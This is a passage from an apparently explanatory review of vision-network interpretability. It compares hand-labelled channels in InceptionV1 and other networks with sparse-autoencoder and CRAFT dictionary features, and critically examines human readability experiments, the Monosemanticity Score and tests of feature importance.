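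CRAFT's dictionary is much smaller than the number of channels, so one dictionary can't contain all the features of a layer in superposition. In the two-channel example, the directions NMF finds depend on the choice of images. If the data include cats, dogs and cars, the only two non-negative directions that rebuild everything exactly are the original channels, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the car is again a mixture of cat and dog. If the data contain only cars, a single direction is enough, and NMF finds (0.6, 0.8). CRAFT's focus on one class therefore partly substitutes for the sparsity used in an SAE.

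The choice of layer also matters because different concepts can merge in a classifier's later layers, as it brings images of one class together. When a concept is hard to interpret, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorize those crops' activations in an earlier layer, which can split the concept into simpler ones.

### Dead features and reconstruction error

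After training, some features in an SAE may be dead, meaning they are zero on every input. If a feature's score is negative for every training vector, the ReLU always returns zero and small changes to the weights make no difference, so gradient descent can't make the feature active again. *CFM* reduces the problem with an extra loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Fewer than 10 of its 8,192 features were dead at the end of training. Researchers discard dead features before interpretation because they have no activating inputs to examine.

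The reconstruction error is the difference between the activation vector and its reconstruction:

*e* = *x* − *x̂*.

The error *e* is the part of the activation vector that the dictionary features don't explain. In *CFM*, the features explain about 73% of the variance in the patch vectors. When Stevens and colleagues change a feature to see how the network's output responds, they add *e* back to the edited reconstruction. Otherwise, the output might change simply because the SAE's reconstruction left out *e*.

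A small reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are correct. In the two-channel example, 1.25 C + 0.25 A rebuilds the activation vector exactly but is a wrong description of the image. A small error also doesn't show that the features are readable. Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs that explained between 89% and 99% of the variance, but the automatic labels scored below 0.5 on average for every SAE.

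### Naming the features

The simplest way to name the features is still to have a person look at images. Gorton divided each feature's activation range into ten equal intervals and drew random images from every interval, to avoid judging the feature by its strongest examples alone.

People can also test a tentative name for a feature on new images. One feature that Stevens and colleagues found in CLIP responded to images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach. It did not respond to images of Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag, which supports the name "Brazil" over "South America". The closest feature in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps.

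A dictionary with thousands of features takes too long to name by hand, so researchers increasingly name them with models that handle both images and text. Chiaburu and colleagues checked their caption-based method against people. Sixteen participants described two features and predicted where each would be active. The language model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' average, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for "branches" and 0.88 against 0.63 for "water". Across 14 images, the model's and participants' scores correlated at 0.62, but with so few images the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The names are often generic because the captions leave out much of what is in the image.

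Another approach starts with a concept and searches for features that match it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use images that people have labelled with attributes. For each attribute, they find the feature whose activity best matches the labels. An SAE may divide one attribute among several features, so they look for further features that cover the images missed so far, and stop when adding more no longer helps. Chance matches are more likely in larger dictionaries, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE.

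Background patches can also produce false matches. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) searched for features in a text-to-image network. Another model outlined each object, and Baker ranked the features using only the patches inside the outlines. Baker then selected the smallest group of features that distinguished the object from its background with at least 95% of the accuracy of the full set. Such searches can help researchers find or remove a particular concept, but they leave a feature unnamed if it matches no concept on the list.

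A feature's match with a label may be a coincidence, so Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. The features matched to "striped belly" should become active only in the second image. As dictionaries grew, the features matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes. Dictionaries of moderate size balanced the two best.

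## InceptionV1 described both ways

InceptionV1 is well suited to comparing channels with dictionary features, because Gorton trained SAEs on the same five layers that the Circuits researchers had catalogued by hand. Lucent, a feature visualization library, includes a converted copy of InceptionV1. One normalisation step in this copy differed slightly from the original, and the differences significantly changed the network's behaviour. Gorton corrected them, so mixed3b:379 in her work is the curve detector that the Circuits researchers studied.

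The dictionaries have twice as many features as channels in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. Training used 5 billion activation vectors, in about 500 passes through the sample. Gorton used a single branch in each of mixed3a and mixed3b, so the mixed3b dictionary has 768 features for the 96 channels of the 5 by 5 branch and doesn't cover the layer's other 384 channels.

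The five dictionaries together have more than two thousand features, and the paper describes only a handful. Gorton calls the paper a very early report. She thinks her examples are representative but doesn't try to prove it, and she doesn't report how many features are readable or how many channels split.

The way she pairs the units also favours the dictionary. For each layer, she picks one feature for its clarity and shows it next to the most similar channel, whether or not that channel is clear. Starting from the clearest channels and finding the nearest features might make the channels look better.

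### Curve detectors and the gaps between them

The curve detectors are a fairer test because the Circuits researchers chose these channels years before anyone trained an SAE on them. Gorton repeated their experiment with drawn curves of many angles and radii, and measured how channels and features responded. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded most at several of the angles that no channel in the family covered.

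The label "curve detector" passes this test. The features are also better evidence than the channels for the original claim that the family as a whole covers curves at every angle.

Gorton plotted the responses in standard deviations, as the original study had done. This scale makes it easy to compare the angles at which units respond, but not the heights of their responses. A unit that has the value 1 at a fraction *p* of positions and 0 everywhere else has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 0.1, a value of 1 lies 3 standard deviations above the average, and if *p* is 0.001, it lies almost 32 above. SAE training favours features that are rarely active, so a taller peak may only mean that the feature is rarer.

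The new features show that the layer represents curves at angles for which it has no dedicated channel, but not that it has a separate detector for each of those angles. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points around a circle, which contains no separate features to find. The SAEs could still lower their loss slightly by adding more features that each covered a narrower arc, and this continued for dozens of features. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, adding features soon stopped helping. The researchers don't know which case is closer to a real network.

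### Channels that split

Other channels look less like single units once a dictionary is available. An SAE rebuilds a channel's value from several features, and a researcher can list the features in which the channel has the largest weights. If these features are active on different images, the channel responds to different things.

Channel mixed3b:376 responds to boundaries and prefers those with fur on one side. It has the largest weight of any channel in feature 95, which responds to boundaries in general. Gorton found that the SAE also has a feature for furry boundaries at the same angle. This finding refines the description of the channel without contradicting it. If a plain boundary activates only the general feature and a furry one activates both, the sum of their contributions would explain the channel's preference for fur.

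The Circuits researchers could not fit conv2d1:44 into any family. The SAE splits this channel into several features with clear descriptions: brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabors. One of these, feature 196, detects a brightness gradient and responds fairly consistently from weak activations to strong ones.

Gorton could recognise many of these features because the catalogue already described similar channels. Colour contrast and complex Gabors, for example, were families in conv2d1. The catalogue was therefore both the description being tested and the standard for judging the new one. This makes features that resemble a known family easier to accept than unfamiliar ones, which are easy to dismiss as noise. Researchers could have dismissed high-low frequency detectors this way in 2020 if they had not looked at them for long enough. None of the cases Gorton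 describes shows that a hand label was simply wrong, but she was not looking for such cases systematically.

### The double-curve channel

Channel mixed3b:359 responds to curves at two very different angles. The Circuits researchers called it a double-curve detector and thought it was probably polysemantic. Gorton found three features in which this channel has a large weight. Two of them respond to curves at one angle each, and the third responds to both.

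She suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE. To check, she trained two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties and compared the maximum activations of the corresponding features. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. An L1 penalty normally makes activations smaller, so the increase suggests that the single-curve features took over the double-curve feature's contribution.

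We would expect this if the network had two separate curve features that shared a channel. But the penalty could produce the same result even if the network used a double-curve feature. Suppose a layer has three channels, and the first responds to both curves. A left curve gives the activation vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a right curve gives (0.6, 0, 0.8). The table shows two ways to describe the left curve with no reconstruction error.

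| Description of the left curve | Features and activations | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for each curve | (0.6, 0.8, 0) at 1 | 1 |
| A double-curve feature and a feature for the side | (1, 0, 0) at 0.6 and (0, 1, 0) at 0.8 | 1.4 |

The first description lowers the loss by 0.4λ, and the same holds for the right curve. This reduction grows with λ, so a higher penalty pushes the SAE harder towards single-curve features. The effect is the same whether the network treats the curves as two separate things or as one shared property with a detail added, because the activation vectors are identical in both cases.

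The experiment therefore shows that the single-curve description is sparser, but not that the network uses it. The weights into the next layer would be better evidence, because they would show whether later channels use the two curves differently. Gorton doesn't report such a test.

*Structuring Sparsity* suggests another possibility by covering all the curve angles with one group of directions. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original curve study, and his coauthors drew curves at angles through a full turn and split the group's response into waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

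The wave that repeats twice per turn has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. The researchers use it to explain why the responses of some curve-related channels repeat after a half-turn. If the two curves that excite mixed3b:359 point in opposite directions, its response could also come from this wave. If so, splitting the channel into two curve features would break up a single pattern in how the layer represents angle. The researchers did not test this explanation on mixed3b:359.

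### Features that cross branches

Each channel belongs to one branch of its layer, and related channels often share a branch. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found all 30 curve-related channels of mixed3b in the layer's 5 by 5 branch, which has a fifth of its channels. If channels were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰.

Larger filters may suit curves better, but filter size can't be the whole explanation, because the 5 by 5 branch of the previous layer, mixed3a, specialises in colour and has no curve detectors. *Branch Specialization* proposes that training reinforces small initial differences, because the early part of a branch learns features that the later part can use, and the later part learns features it can build from those.

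Dictionary features follow this pattern only loosely. In Gorton's later SAE for all of mixed3b, some features had almost no positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch. The features most concentrated in that branch were disproportionately curve detectors, which agrees with the hand labels.

But even these curve features have about a fifth or more of their positive weight on channels in other branches, where the catalogue lists no curve-related channels. Perhaps those channels carry information about curves that people missed when labelling them. Or they might respond to things that often appear with curves, which the SAE has mixed into its curve features. The dictionary weights are consistent with both explanations.

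Gorton trained her mixed3a dictionary on the 3 by 3 branch. All nine of that layer's black-and-white detectors are in the 5 by 5 branch, so her dictionary could neither confirm nor refine their hand labels.

### Whether the families survive

The Circuits researchers grouped channels into families but suspected that some families were only convenient categories. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) looked for the families in mixed3b automatically. A group crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns how a feature changes when the image is rotated or flipped. Its encoder receives the activation vector for the original image, and its decoder reconstructs the vectors for 32 versions of that image: 16 rotations of the image and 16 of its mirror image.

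Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of weights, one for each version. To compare two features, Gorton rearranged the blocks of one to match every rotation and flip, and kept the highest similarity. Under this measure, two curve detectors at different angles can be almost identical. She then placed all the features on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.

The clusters on the crosscoder's map largely matched the families people had identified by hand. A standard SAE trained on the same layer showed some structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less clear. Some families had no sharp internal divisions even on the crosscoder's map. The cluster of corners and divots, for example, changed gradually from angular shapes to curved ones.

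This agreement supports the catalogue, but the two groupings are not fully independent. The Circuits researchers often grouped channels into families because they looked like rotated copies of one another, and the crosscoder's measure is designed to treat rotated copies as similar. Gorton also judged the agreement from the map, without scoring it.

Her test of individual features depends less on how the researchers defined the families. She compared each feature's 32 blocks with one another to see which rotations left the feature unchanged. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched after a half-turn. These results fit the labels "curve" and "line", because a line looks the same after a half-turn and a curve doesn't.

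### Later layers

There is no full catalogue of channels beyond mixed3b, so researchers have less to compare features from later layers with. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Each SAE had 16 times as many features as its layer had channels and kept 32 active for each activation vector. It trained on about a billion vectors, using the ten with the largest norms from each image, so weak activations are probably even less well represented than in Gorton's sample.

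In mixed4a, features concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch seemed to detect complex shapes, as *Branch Specialization* had suggested from the channels. In mixed4b, features in this branch mostly responded to animals in particular poses or in particular parts of the image. Its features were more varied in mixed4c, and seemed specific to particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. Colour features in mixed4d had much of their weight in a 1 by 1 branch. Specialisation was only partial, since animal-part features in mixed4d typically had between 40% and 60% of their weight in the 5 by 5 branch.

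Bozoukov also traced a circuit by removing the activity most closely related to a feature and looking for the largest effect in the next layer. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b both led to one animal feature in mixed4c, which led to features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs in mixed4d. The first step resembles the channel circuit for dog heads facing left and right.

Bozoukov reports that earlier work by Gorton on mixed5b, near the end of the network, also found readable features behind polysemantic channels and a circuit linking mixed5a to mixed5b. In a preliminary experiment, Gorton found that most mixed5b features were spread across branches and only a small fraction were highly concentrated in the 5×5 branch. Features in mixed4e looked more like those in mixed3b.

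These results extend the dictionary approach to layers where hand labelling had become difficult, but they are again selected examples. The labels can also be uncertain. Bozoukov describes the animal feature in the mixed4c circuit in one place as a detector of animal faces and in another as a detector of animals near the bottom of the image. Testing a curve detector on drawn curves could settle a similar question, but nobody has run a comparable test on this animal feature.

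## Which unit people find easier to read

Gorton and Bozoukov chose the examples themselves and also judged how clear they were. A fairer comparison needs units that nobody selected for clarity and judges who don't know what the researchers hope to find. Several groups have borrowed a method from experimental psychology for this. They show people images that strongly activate a unit, ask them to predict how it will respond to a new image, and count the correct predictions.

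### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using InceptionV1. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a channel, and on the other side nine that activate it least. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant picks the one they think activates the channel strongly. Guessing is right half the time.

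In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images. Without examples, they did little better than chance. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Participants did slightly better on channels hand-picked for clarity than on random ones, but that difference was not significant either.

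These scores are high partly because the researchers made the task as easy as they could, to find an upper limit. They admitted that they often found participants' correct answers surprising and couldn't explain them. Three participants said that the least activating images were important to their decisions.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the task to nine networks, with around 84 units from each and more than 1,900 participants. They found that neither bigger networks nor bigger training sets led to more readable units. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every network, and none of the newer networks beat InceptionV1.

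The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same examples but took the two new photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that point still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do, but accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognise little about a unit beyond its very strongest responses.

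Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder version was unfair, because a unit might respond to one thing at its highest activations and to another at lower ones. They found that activations tail off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top, and concluded that the easy and hard photographs probably reflect the same behaviour. But a unit can still respond to two concepts even if its activations tail off smoothly. Oikarinen and Weng's channel 136, for example, responds to snow at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

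Both studies tested only units built into the networks, which were channels in the convolutional networks and neurons from the feed-forward layers in the transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this approach assumes that networks represent features in single units.

### The same task with dictionary features

Colin and colleagues used the task to compare channels with dictionary features. They note that Bricken and colleagues made a similar comparison in a language model in 2023 and found the dictionary features much easier to read, but that a single author rated all 162 units.

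For their three experiments, Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the checks on practice, attention and speed. Each participant saw either channels or dictionary features and answered 40 questions, each about a different unit. The researchers used 80 channels from ResNet50, spread over 43 layers, and 80 from VGG16, an older convolutional network, spread over 11 layers. They found a matching dictionary feature for each channel in four steps:

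1. Take the 300 photographs that activate the channel most.
2. Use CRAFT, the factorization method that Fel and colleagues developed, to learn ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those photographs.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten.
4. Take the channel's 2,500 most activating and 400 least activating photographs, rank them again by this direction, and draw the examples from the new ranking.

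If a channel responds to both snow and dogs, CRAFT should ideally give each its own direction, so a participant would see examples of only one. The researchers also checked that the directions mattered to the network's decisions about as much as the matching channels did, so that readable but irrelevant directions would not give the dictionary an advantage.

The first experiment used the original task with ResNet50. While running it, the researchers noticed that participants could sometimes choose the correct photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if the least activating images all show monkeys and one of the two new photographs also shows a monkey, a participant can simply pick the other photograph.

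For the second experiment, the researchers therefore chose contrast images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones. If a channel responds to fish scales and its top images are all of fish, the contrast images should also show fish. When a category had too few images, they used broader ones from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. They left out one unit for which this failed. The third experiment repeated the controlled task with VGG16.

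| Experiment | Channels | Dictionary features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, similar categories on both sides | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, similar categories on both sides | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

The dictionary features did better in all three experiments, and each difference was statistically significant. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points.

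The control lowered the score for channels by 2.6 points, as we would expect from removing a shortcut. The score for dictionary features rose by 1.6 points, although the control should not have made the task easier. The intervals for the two dictionary scores overlap, so the rise may be due to chance, and the true advantage in ResNet50 may be somewhat smaller than 8.9 points.

Guessing narrows the gap between the two scores. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed between the two photographs, the channels' score of 76.2% means that they recognised the pattern about 52% of the time, and the dictionary features' score of 85.1% means that they recognised it about 70% of the time. By this rough estimate, the dictionary features are clearly easier to read, but people could still read the channels about half the time.

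### Deeper layers and a changed ranking

Dictionary features were easier to read in deeper layers. The correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For channels, it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionary features grows with depth. This would fit with what the Circuits researchers found in InceptionV1, where channels were harder to label in later layers.

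However, two correlations may not reliably differ even when only one is significant. A rough calculation that treats the channels and features as independent samples gives *p* values of about 0.09 for the difference in ResNet50 and 0.34 for the difference in VGG16. The growing advantage is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it.

Colin and colleagues also asked whether the choice of unit affects which network appears more readable. They first measured how close each dictionary's directions are to single channels by averaging the score introduced earlier over all the directions. That score is 1 for a single channel and 0 for an even mixture of all channels. The resulting axis-alignment score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

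The score is (√*p* − √*m*) / (√*p* − 1) for a direction with equal weights on *m* of a layer's *p* channels and zero weight on the rest. In a layer with 256 channels, a score of 0.40 corresponds to equal weights on 100 channels, and a score of 0.45 to equal weights on about 86. The learned directions have unequal weights, so a few channels may dominate them, but a typical direction in either network is far from a single channel.

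On channels, the two networks were about equally readable, at 76.2% for ResNet50 and 77.1% for VGG16. On dictionary features, ResNet50 was ahead by 85.1% to 81.5%, a significant difference. Zimmermann and two co-authors had published an automated version of the task in 2024, in which an image-similarity measure replaces the participants. According to Colin and colleagues, VGG16 scored slightly higher than ResNet50 on single units in that version, at 89.27% to 87.40%. The choice of unit could therefore change which of two networks appears easier to understand.

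Colin and colleagues explain the change by superposition. They suggest that ResNet50 stores more features than VGG16 and spreads them over more channels, so tests of single channels underestimate how readable it is. The axis-alignment scores fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because directions can be spread over several channels without overlapping, as in Shi and colleagues' example of rotated features. Unlike the standard VGG16, ResNet50 also uses batch normalization, which reduced the number of readable channels in AlexNet. The spread could therefore come from a rotation of the axes rather than from more features.

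### Ten directions at a time

The dictionaries in these experiments were very different from SAEs. An SAE typically learns thousands of features from a large sample of a layer's activity. Colin and colleagues fitted a separate dictionary of ten directions for each channel, using only the 300 photographs that activated that channel most. CRAFT also has no encoder that could respond to the wrong features.

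These differences could help or harm the dictionary features. A small dictionary fitted to 300 similar photographs avoids some SAE problems, such as a "bird" feature that stays inactive on sparrows. But a larger dictionary might separate concepts that a dictionary of ten directions has to combine. The result is direct evidence that some directions are easier to read than channels, but only indirect evidence that SAEs find such directions. Colin and colleagues call for tests of dictionaries trained on full layers.

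The researchers also tested only the most prominent of the ten directions in each small dictionary. They had a good reason, because a random direction might have captured only noise, and choosing the one most important for the network's predictions would have favoured the dictionary. But the scores don't describe a typical direction, and explaining a whole layer would also involve the untested ones.

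The result is also limited because all the strongly activating examples of a dictionary feature came from the 2,500 photographs that most activated one channel. These are only 5% of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The feature might respond just as strongly to something quite different in the other photographs, and participants would not have seen it. The experiments show that sorting a channel's photographs by a learned feature gives clearer groups than sorting them by the channel itself.

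### Getting the answer by elimination

The shortcut that Colin and colleagues noticed was large enough to distort comparisons between networks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and three co-authors tested how well people do with almost no information from the strongly activating examples. They replaced these examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, and kept the least activating images.

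If the task measured only how well people understand the unit, they should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above chance. People had apparently learned what the unit does not respond to and picked the other photograph. This may also be how some of Borowski and colleagues' participants found answers that the researchers couldn't explain.

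The shortcut adds 10 points to ResNet50's score and fewer than 4 to that of the transformer, ViT-B/32. ResNet50 beat ViT-B/32 by only about 3 points in the 2023 study, so correcting for the shortcut reverses their order.

Elimination could also affect the comparison between channels and dictionary features. Dictionary features' 4.7-point advantage in the first experiment is less than half of what elimination added for ResNet50's channels. If the least activating images were easier to rule out for dictionary features than for channels, that alone might explain the advantage. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports no such baseline for dictionary features, so we can't subtract the effect of elimination.

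The second experiment makes this explanation less likely, because the advantage grew when similar categories were used on both sides of the screen. But the researchers looked through the trials and concluded that this control had only partly worked. The dictionary features were probably easier to read, but the experiments don't show by how much.

### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. In both, they see a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps that estimate where in each photograph the feature responds.

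In the first task, called localizability, the participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond. The researchers compare the click with a heatmap of that photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the one clicked, and *p*_μ the share of pixels below the heatmap's average. The score is

*s* = 0.5 · *p* / *p*_μ if *p* is below *p*_μ, and

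*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 · (*p* − *p*_μ) / (1 − *p*_μ) otherwise.

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. If 80% of pixels are below the average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 90% of pixels scores 0.75.

The paper treats 0.5 as chance, but a person clicking at random would average 0.75 − 0.5*p*_μ, or 0.35 in this example. Random clicks score lower on features that respond in one small spot, because most of the heatmap is below its average. A high score on such features is therefore more impressive than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

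In the second task, called semanticity, the participant describes the feature in a short phrase and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers measure plausibility by using CLIP to compare the description with crops from the photographs that strongly activate the feature. They measure agreement as the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the final representations of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised models that learned to classify images from labelled examples. The other four are foundation models, meant for many tasks. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers chose the three features that contributed most to each network's prediction. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives each network's median scores, with localizability multiplied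 by 100, and its average confidence.

| Network | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
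| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size as the foundation models, scored higher than all four of them on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are small in absolute terms, but chance level is 0.19 and the highest score was only about 0.35. The SAEs reconstructed the foundation models' activations at least as accurately as those of the supervised models, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain the gap.

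The choice of photographs might explain some of the difference between supervised and foundation models. The researchers selected features for their importance in classifying ImageNet photographs, a task close to what the supervised models had trained for. This selection may have missed readable features that a foundation model has for other purposes.

The best predictor of readability was how concentrated a feature's response was within the image. To measure concentration, the researchers applied the formula for axis alignment to the pixels of a heatmap instead of the weights on channels. Networks with more concentrated features had higher localizability, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the comparison included only six networks.

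People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 had the lowest scores for localizability and agreement. A researcher who finds a dictionary's features clear may be overconfident in the same way, so accuracy on new images is better evidence than an impression of clarity.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* compares SAE features across networks but doesn't test neurons, so it doesn't show that SAE features are more readable than neurons. The researchers chose SAEs because they assumed that individual neurons are often polysemantic. Their results do show that an SAE doesn't guarantee readable features, since the same method gave features of very different clarity in different networks. The two new tasks would work equally well on neurons, so they could provide the direct comparison with SAE features that the CRAFT experiments lack.

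### A score that compares SAE features with neurons

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* makes this comparison with an automatic score. The Monosemanticity Score measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another, in three steps:

1. Record the unit's activation on each image and rescale the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result *a*ₙ for image *n*.
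2. Run each image through a second network, and measure the similarity *s*ₙₘ of every pair of images by the angle between their vectors.
3. Average the similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly:

MS = Σ *a*ₙ *a*ₘ *s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ *a*ₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images.

Suppose a unit has the value 1 on two photographs of koalas and 0.5 on a photograph of a car. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the car photograph. The weights of the three pairs are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is (0.9 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.6. If the unit had the value 0 on the car, the score would be 0.9.

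The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature that is active on only a few images would score close to zero no matter how similar those images are. The paper reports scores as high as 1.00 for such features. Only a weighted average, which divides by the total weight, can produce those scores.

When the researchers applied the score to two of CLIP's middle layers, the best neuron scored 0.50 and the worst 0.47. In an SAE with as many features as the layer had neurons, the best feature scored 0.80 in one layer and 0.84 in the other, while the worst scored 0.41 and 0.37. With 64 times as many features, the best scored 1.00 in both layers and the worst scored 0.20 and 0.14. At the network's last layer, about 90% of the features in the same-sized SAE scored higher than the original neurons, so the improvement doesn't depend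 on having more units.

However, these neurons are a weak baseline because they are coordinates of the residual stream or the network's final output, not hidden neurons of the feed-forward layers.

The score itself also favours units that are usually silent. A residual-stream coordinate can be positive or negative, so a typical image may have a value near 0.5 after rescaling, which gives a pair of typical images a weight of about 0.25. Among 50,000 photographs there are more than a billion such pairs, which together far outweigh the few pairs at the top of the range. The coordinate's score therefore ends up close to the average similarity of any two photographs, even if its strongest images all show koalas. If an SAE feature is zero on most photographs, those photographs don't affect its score.

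The narrow range of the neurons' scores, from 0.47 to 0.50, fits this explanation. A later version of the paper reports a score of 0.01 for the best neuron in the last layer, compared with 0.82 for the best feature of the same-sized SAE. The neurons' scores probably fell because the later version uses a different measure of image similarity, one that puts two arbitrary photographs near zero.

Stricter sparsity raised the scores of SAE features too, but it reduced the share of variance in the activations that the SAE explained, from 74.9% with 50 active features per image to 31.3% with one. Sparsity may also matter less to people than it does to the score. Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how rarely a unit is active and how well people could read it, although they tested only channels and neurons.

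The researchers compared the Monosemanticity Score with people's judgements. They showed participants the 16 most strongly activating images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers checked whether the majority chose the unit with the higher score. They concluded that the score matches human perception, which would make it a reasonable guide to how coherent a unit's top images look. But participants couldn't see the unit's responses to thousands of ordinary images, where the score separates neurons from SAE features most sharply.

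## Which unit better explains what the network computes

People can recognise what a unit responds to even if the network makes little use of it. For example, a feature for graffiti may have very consistent top-activating images and still have no influence on which photographs the network labels "freight car". To find out whether a unit matters, researchers have to measure its effect on the output.

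### Three ways to test a unit

The test that needs the least computation, gradient times input, measures sensitivity. It multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Suppose a unit has the value 3, and raising it by 0.1 raises the "teapot" score by 0.02. The gradient is 0.2, so the unit's importance is 0.6. For a direction *d*, the gradient is the dot product of *d* with the channels' gradients, so the test works for both channels and dictionary features.

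The second test changes the unit's activity and runs the rest of the network again. Researchers call this ablation if they remove the activity and steering if they raise or lower it to a chosen value. The test measures the actual change in the output, whereas a gradient only predicts the effect of a small change to the unit. However, the edited activation vector may be one that the network would never produce from a photograph.

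Both tests can miss units that provide the same evidence. Suppose the output is min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂) and both units have the value 1. Changing either one slightly has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Removing only one also leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

The third test evaluates a whole dictionary. Researchers replace a layer's activation vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions of them, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much accuracy the network loses. Using the full set of channels loses no accuracy because it leaves the vectors unchanged, so a fair comparison limits how many channels can be active.

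Explained variance is a poor substitute for this test, because the variance a dictionary misses could be noise or could include the details that distinguish two breeds of dog. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the two measures can disagree in language models. They compared transcoders, which are dictionaries that learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input, with the block's own most active neurons. With a trained linear correction, the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, even though the neurons reconstructed the block's output less accurately.

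### Sensitivity of matched channels and features

Colin and colleagues used gradient times input to measure the importance of the channels and CRAFT features from their reading experiments. They measured each unit on the 300 images that activated it most, then compared each feature with its matching channel.

In ResNet50, the average difference was 0.0002 across 78 pairs, which was not significant (*p* = 0.36). In VGG16, the average difference was 0.002 across 77 pairs, favouring the dictionary features (*p* = 0.001). These averages are about 0.1 and 0.4 times the standard deviation of the differences, so even the significant advantage is modest.

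Similar importance doesn't show that the network computes with these features. A direction halfway between two important channels can also have a large gradient, even if no part of the network uses that mixture as a unit.

### Suppressing one feature

Stevens and colleagues tested SAE features in vision transformers by changing them. They encode each patch's activation vector *x*, change one feature's activation from *z* to *z*′, decode the result and add back the reconstruction error. Everything else cancels out, so the edited vector is

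*x*′ = *x* + (*z*′ − *z*)*d*,

where *d* is the feature's direction. The edit therefore moves the original vector along a single direction, and the encoder matters only because it supplies *z*.

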